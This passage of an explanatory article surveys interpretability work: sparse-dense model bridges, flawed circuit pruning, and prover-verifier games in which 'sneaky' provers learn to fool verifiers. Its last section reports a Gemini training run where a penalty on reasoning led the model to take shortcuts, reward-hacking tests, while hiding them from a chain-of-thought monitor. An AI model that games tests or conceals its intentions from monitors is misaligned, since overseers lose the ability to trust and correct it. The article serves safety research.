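1. **Prediction:** the sparse model must predict the next token well by itself.
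2. **Translation:** f(d_i) should be close to s_i, and g(s_i) should be close to d_i. The measure is the squared error relative to the size of the target.
3. **Dense to sparse:** the program runs the dense model up to point i, encodes its values and finishes the calculation in the sparse model. The result should match the dense model's own prediction.
4. **Sparse to dense:** the program starts in the sparse model, decodes its values at point i and finishes in the dense model. This result should also match the dense model's prediction.

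The mixed runs are needed because a translation can have a small average error and still lose the detail that later layers depend on. A model with four attention layers and four layers of neurons could be combined with its partner in 2⁸, or 256, ways, but training uses only the combinations that switch from one model to the other once.

With the bridges in place, someone can change a readable channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one:

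change in the dense model = strength × (desired value − current value) × decoder's weights for that channel

Suppose a channel's value is +2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one. Making a double mark look like a single one requires lowering the value by 4. If the decoder's weights from this channel to two of the dense model's channels are 0.1 and −0.3, then at full strength the edit changes those two channels by −0.4 and +1.2.

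Gao and colleagues tried this on a small four-layer dense model. For the quotation task, they gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted the channel that stores the type of mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The other experiment had a weaker result. In Python, a colon follows `while True` but not `return True`. The researchers found a sparse channel that was strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and shifted this channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the quotation experiment, which suggests that the edit changed only part of what the dense model uses to predict the colon.

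Both results are evidence that a readable channel can correspond to something that matters in a dense model. They are weaker evidence about whether the two models solve the task in the same steps, since different mechanisms could use the same information. The researchers describe these results, which cover two hand-picked channels, as preliminary.

The sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so it doesn't reduce the dense model's accuracy, but it needs testing. It also has to match the dense model's performance, which again raises the problem of how much computing sparse models need. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting a bridged model to a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusing harmful requests.

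### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows programme published a replication that used short English stories instead of code. The model had three tasks: to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", to complete sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", and to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

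The main result held for both pronoun tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one at the same task loss. For question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but further tests gave reasons to doubt that they matched what the models did.

In the most striking test, the researcher made the task nonsensical by changing the right answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which no sensible model of English would predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the normal one, which needed about 10 nodes, but a method that only uncovered existing mechanisms shouldn't have found any circuit for it.

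Pruning might do this by removing only one of two units that oppose each other. Suppose that after a male name, one unit adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. They cancel out in the full model, which never predicts "is" there. If pruning deletes the second unit but keeps the first, the remaining circuit predicts "is" with confidence.

Some units also behaved differently in the pruned circuits than in the complete model. In one circuit, a neuron layer's output to one channel was negative for questions and close to zero elsewhere, and the circuit used it to choose the punctuation. In the complete model, the same output did not distinguish questions from statements. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, although it focused on the name in the complete model. The circuit did not need that focus because it kept only signals that were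 strong on names and weak on everything else.

The last test used prompts unlike those used for pruning. The researcher pruned a model on sentences that always named one man and one woman. A circuit could solve these by finding the gender of the person at the store, or by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. This shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found a circuit that got the same-gender sentences wrong almost every time.

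These circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's because the replication replaced deleted values with zero instead of their average. Using zero usually made circuits much smaller. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Another problem is that transformers rescale their internal values before the final prediction. Pruning shrinks those values, so the rescaling magnifies the small circuit's contribution. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original level, circuits became much larger, and results on the new sentences improved for one model but worsened for another.

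The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. That seems right. The bracket circuit, for instance, predicted errors in the complete model, a test that doesn't depend on pruning. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is less certain because it relies on the pruning method, and nobody has shown whether it would hold with a better one.

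Gao and colleagues had already warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They describe a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which their circuits do not fully pass. It requires that the result stay the same when we swap two values of a node that the explanation treats as having the same meaning, or replace an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other texts.

### Explaining one weight at a time

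A way to avoid the pruning problem is to study each weight across all kinds of text, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for OpenAI's sparse model and for the sparse and dense models from the replication:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
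2. Ask a language model to write short rules in Python that say when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it everywhere else instead.
4. Accept the best rule if the places it picks out recover at least 75% of the loss and all other places recover at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text.

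For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 90%. Restoring it only everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.0009, a recovery of 10%, so the rule passes.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights with an acceptable rule. The last column counts only those whose rules worked reliably across ten new samples of text:

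| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models lead by a wide margin, and the margin grows under the stricter tests. This is evidence for sparse training that doesn't depend on circuits found by pruning. In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds to numbers, and the rules for its input weights show that some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

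Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Part of the reason may be that the rules can refer only to nearby words, not to meaning or anything earlier in the text. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. A developer who knew a weight mattered after the word "import" would still need to find out how it changed the prediction.

### Starting from an ordinary model

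Other researchers have tried to get small circuits without the cost of training a sparse model from the beginning. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense matrix of weights W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This creates intermediate units that each read a few inputs through A and write to a few outputs through B. A unit with five inputs and four outputs has nine connections but affects 20 entries of W, so a limited number of units can approximate a dense matrix.

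Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model. The errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. They also tried it on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and more recent model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

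In the same study, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model barely changed or even improved performance on two of four tasks, so those circuits were not necessary for those tasks. This fits the doubts the replication raised. But about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, a far larger share than in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the result is weak evidence about those models.

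Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make only the attention sparse. They add a gate to each link between two tokens in an existing model, then continue training it to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss at a chosen target. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, only 0.44% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Some circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges afterwards. The performance loss is small, and the model is much larger than OpenAI's sparse ones, but the method simplifies only where information travels, so neurons can still mix meanings as before.

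Both methods change the model, so their circuits describe the new version and may not describe the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that changing the model may not always be necessary. They looked for circuits among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model Meta released in 2024. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its ability to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

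Earlier work had suggested that neuron circuits were much larger, partly because researchers had often measured a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons' signals together. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between these circuits and those found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal signals into clearer parts.

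Arora and colleagues also studied how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

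These edits show that the neurons influence the answer in the expected way. However, the circuit sizes depend on mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues consider an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their estimated effects rather than searching for the set with the lowest loss, which probably leaves less room for misleading combinations. A person chose the 23 neurons in the Dallas example, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons to interpret easily.

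## A solver that is accurate and a translator that makes its solutions checkable

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out some steps before its answer. People can check these steps without knowing anything about the model's neurons or weights. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. The paper distinguishes a legible solution from an explanation, which describes how the model reasoned, whether or not that reasoning was correct.

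A legible solution can therefore be a good proof without being faithful to how the model found the answer. If a model remembers an answer from its training data and then writes a valid derivation, the derivation proves the answer even though the model didn't use it to get there. That is often enough in mathematics, but not when someone is refused a loan in the United States, where the lender must give the factors it actually used.

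### Provers, verifiers and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with the model's solutions from before this training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

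To keep solutions readable, the researchers adapted a training method called a prover-verifier game:

1. A small language model, the verifier, learns to score how likely a solution is to be correct. Its training problems have known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
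3. In the sneaky role, the same model earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin another round, with both models back at their original weights.

The game's first goal is completeness, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. The second is soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. A prover in the sneaky role supplies wrong solutions that look right, so the verifier can't succeed by rewarding a neat layout.

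In the version that worked best, the program compares each solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution that is 0.8 above average gets +0.8 if it suits the prover's role and −0.8 if it does not. This penalizes the helpful prover for a convincing mistake as much as it rewards the sneaky prover for one. Another version put correctness ahead of the verifier's score and worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

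Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although the game used no human judgements. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct much more often. Contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

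The method depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. It worked with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much compute as the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The helpful prover was still only 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This 20-point loss is the "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated it, because the prover had to use the same text for its working and its proof. Having to keep its working checkable probably led it to make more mistakes. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a proof.

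### A solver and a separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this idea on similar problems. Their method works as follows:

1. They train a solver, based on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, only to get answers right. They then freeze it.
2. They divide 16,000 problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the translators, and collect 16 of the solver's solutions to each problem.
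3. A "faithful" translator, also based on Llama 2 7B, reads the problem and the solver's solution. It rewrites the solution in clear steps and keeps the solver's answer.
4. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that ends with a different one.
5. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
6. Both translators train against the verifier, and the cycle repeats for eight rounds.

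"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The translator is prompted to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. The training for the bridges between sparse and dense language models was stricter because it also compared the two models' internal values.

These are the results on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
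|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

Adding the translator reduced the number of correct answers in the whole test by about one. Its answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases, so they disagreed on about two problems. But the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that copied the answer and wrote no steps would have scored 57.0%. The design therefore avoids the legibility tax almost by construction, and it is harder to establish whether the translations are easier to check.

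There is much less evidence on that. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed the faithful translator's solutions becoming shorter and more structured. But they ran no experiments with human readers, and a preliminary test with a smaller, half-billion-parameter verifier showed only limited improvement.

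The 22.3% is almost 35 points below the solver's accuracy, but that gap is also a poor estimate of the usual legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues lost 20 points. Their prover had already learned from varied mathematical text, while Kim and Lee's started at 9.6%. The two studies also used different models, prompts and training algorithms.

Kim and Lee suggest another possible cause of the lost accuracy, which is that their ordinary prover did no reasoning before it began its proof. If so, letting a single model reason privately before writing its proof might recover much of that accuracy without a separate translator. They propose testing this.

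### What the equilibrium guarantees

Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised form of the game, in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the translators then respond as well as they can. They show that this game is in equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is both complete and sound. Because the solver may sometimes be wrong, completeness here means accepting every translation that has a correct answer.

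The argument that an equilibrium must have these properties is short:

- A verifier that labels every solution correctly has a loss of zero, so a verifier that moves first will not settle for a higher loss.
- If the verifier gave a correct translation less than full marks, its loss would be above zero.
- If any wrong solution could earn a score above zero, the sneaky translator would write it, and the verifier's loss would again be above zero.
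- If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by changing it back, because the reward ranks every translation with the solver's answer above every translation without it.

Real training may not reach this equilibrium, since that requires a perfect verifier and translators that find every weakness. Even the equilibrium doesn't guarantee readable steps, because if the verifier could solve every problem by itself, the theorem would hold even if each translation were just a number. The steps help a verifier only if it can follow a solution it could not have found, which may be why a verifier as large as the prover failed in the earlier study.

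### One problem from start to finish

Kim and Lee print the models' solutions to a problem in which a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is the total, 42 + 126 = 168.

| Model | Calculation shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |
| Solver after training | 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
| Faithful translator before training | 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
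| Faithful translator after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 168 |
| Sneaky translator after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |

The untrained translator was wordy and used two steps to restate the question. Kim and Lee present the trained translator's version as an improvement because it is much shorter and more direct. But it leaves out the addition, and none of its steps produces 168.

The trained translators show the same calculation and differ only in the final number, so a reader can't tell which solution is right by checking the steps. The reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing addition. Someone in a hurry might even prefer the sneaky version, since its answer at least matches its last line.

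Training could allow this if the verifier does the addition itself. Suppose it gives the faithful version a 90% chance of being correct and the sneaky version 20%. Under the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, its losses are 0.11 and 0.22. Both are small, and the faithful translator gets a high score despite the gap in its proof, so training does little to restore the missing line. We can't tell from one printed example how often this happens, but the example shows why higher verifier scores can't replace a study with human readers.

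### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. Suppose it had answered 126 to the library problem. The faithful translator would still have to end with 126, so both translators would be arguing for a wrong answer, as Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof. In the idealised game, only the verifier protects the user from this. If it is sound, it rejects every argument for 126, so the user gets the wrong answer with a clear warning.

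With an imperfect verifier, a translator trained to be convincing could make the mistake harder to notice. The reward used in training therefore differs from the one in the theorem. The program samples four translations at a time and measures how many standard deviations each score is above the group's average:

| Faithful translator's output | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
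|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, 1.0 above average | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Keeps the answer, 0.2 above average | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Keeps the answer, at or below average | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Changes the answer | −2.0 | −2.0 |

This reward discourages very persuasive arguments for wrong answers, but it doesn't encourage the translator to expose the error. In a group of four, no score can be two standard deviations above the average, so even the most convincing defence of 126 earns more than one the verifier finds unconvincing, and a defence that scores barely above average earns the most. The theorem doesn't cover this reward, because it sometimes penalises changing the answer no more than writing a weak translation.

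A translator that noticed the mistake and corrected 126 to 168 would also get −2. Penalizing the correction has a benefit, though it sounds perverse. If the translator silently repaired errors, an operator could no longer tell from the translations how reliable the solver was.

The accuracy figures don't show how often the verifier accepts the solver's wrong answers after translation, which users would need to know. If it accepted one in ten of them, for example, the system would present a wrong answer as verified on 4.3% of all problems.

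### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Freezing the solver also means that its working isn't trained to look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this matters for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Training mostly scores their final answers, so their reasoning may contain things they have learned to keep out of those answers, such as a plan to cheat, and an automated monitor can look for them. Kirchner and colleagues similarly warned that training the reasoning to be legible might teach a model to hide its intentions.

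*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which this pressure arose by accident. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

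An invented set of rewards shows what such a penalty can do. Suppose that a shortcut earns 1.0, honest work earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning costs 0.5:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work better than an open shortcut, as its designers would want, but a silent shortcut is better still.

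According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs accurately track shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

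Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one small, non-production run. Dragan and Popa cite the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly recommends that, other things being equal, developers across the industry avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

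Reasoning that is left alone can still be incomplete. Even at the start of Google's run, the model's reasoning left out roughly one in nine of the shortcuts it took, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported such omissions.

In a system with a translator, the translation and the solver's own working therefore have different uses. The translation can help someone check the answer, but it is poor evidence of whether the solver cheated, because training has shaped it to satisfy a verifier. To detect cheating, an operator should keep the solver's working and monitor it. That working may be hard to read, however, because the solver is trained only to get answers right, and the same kind of training made the solutions of Kirchner and colleagues' first model unintelligible.
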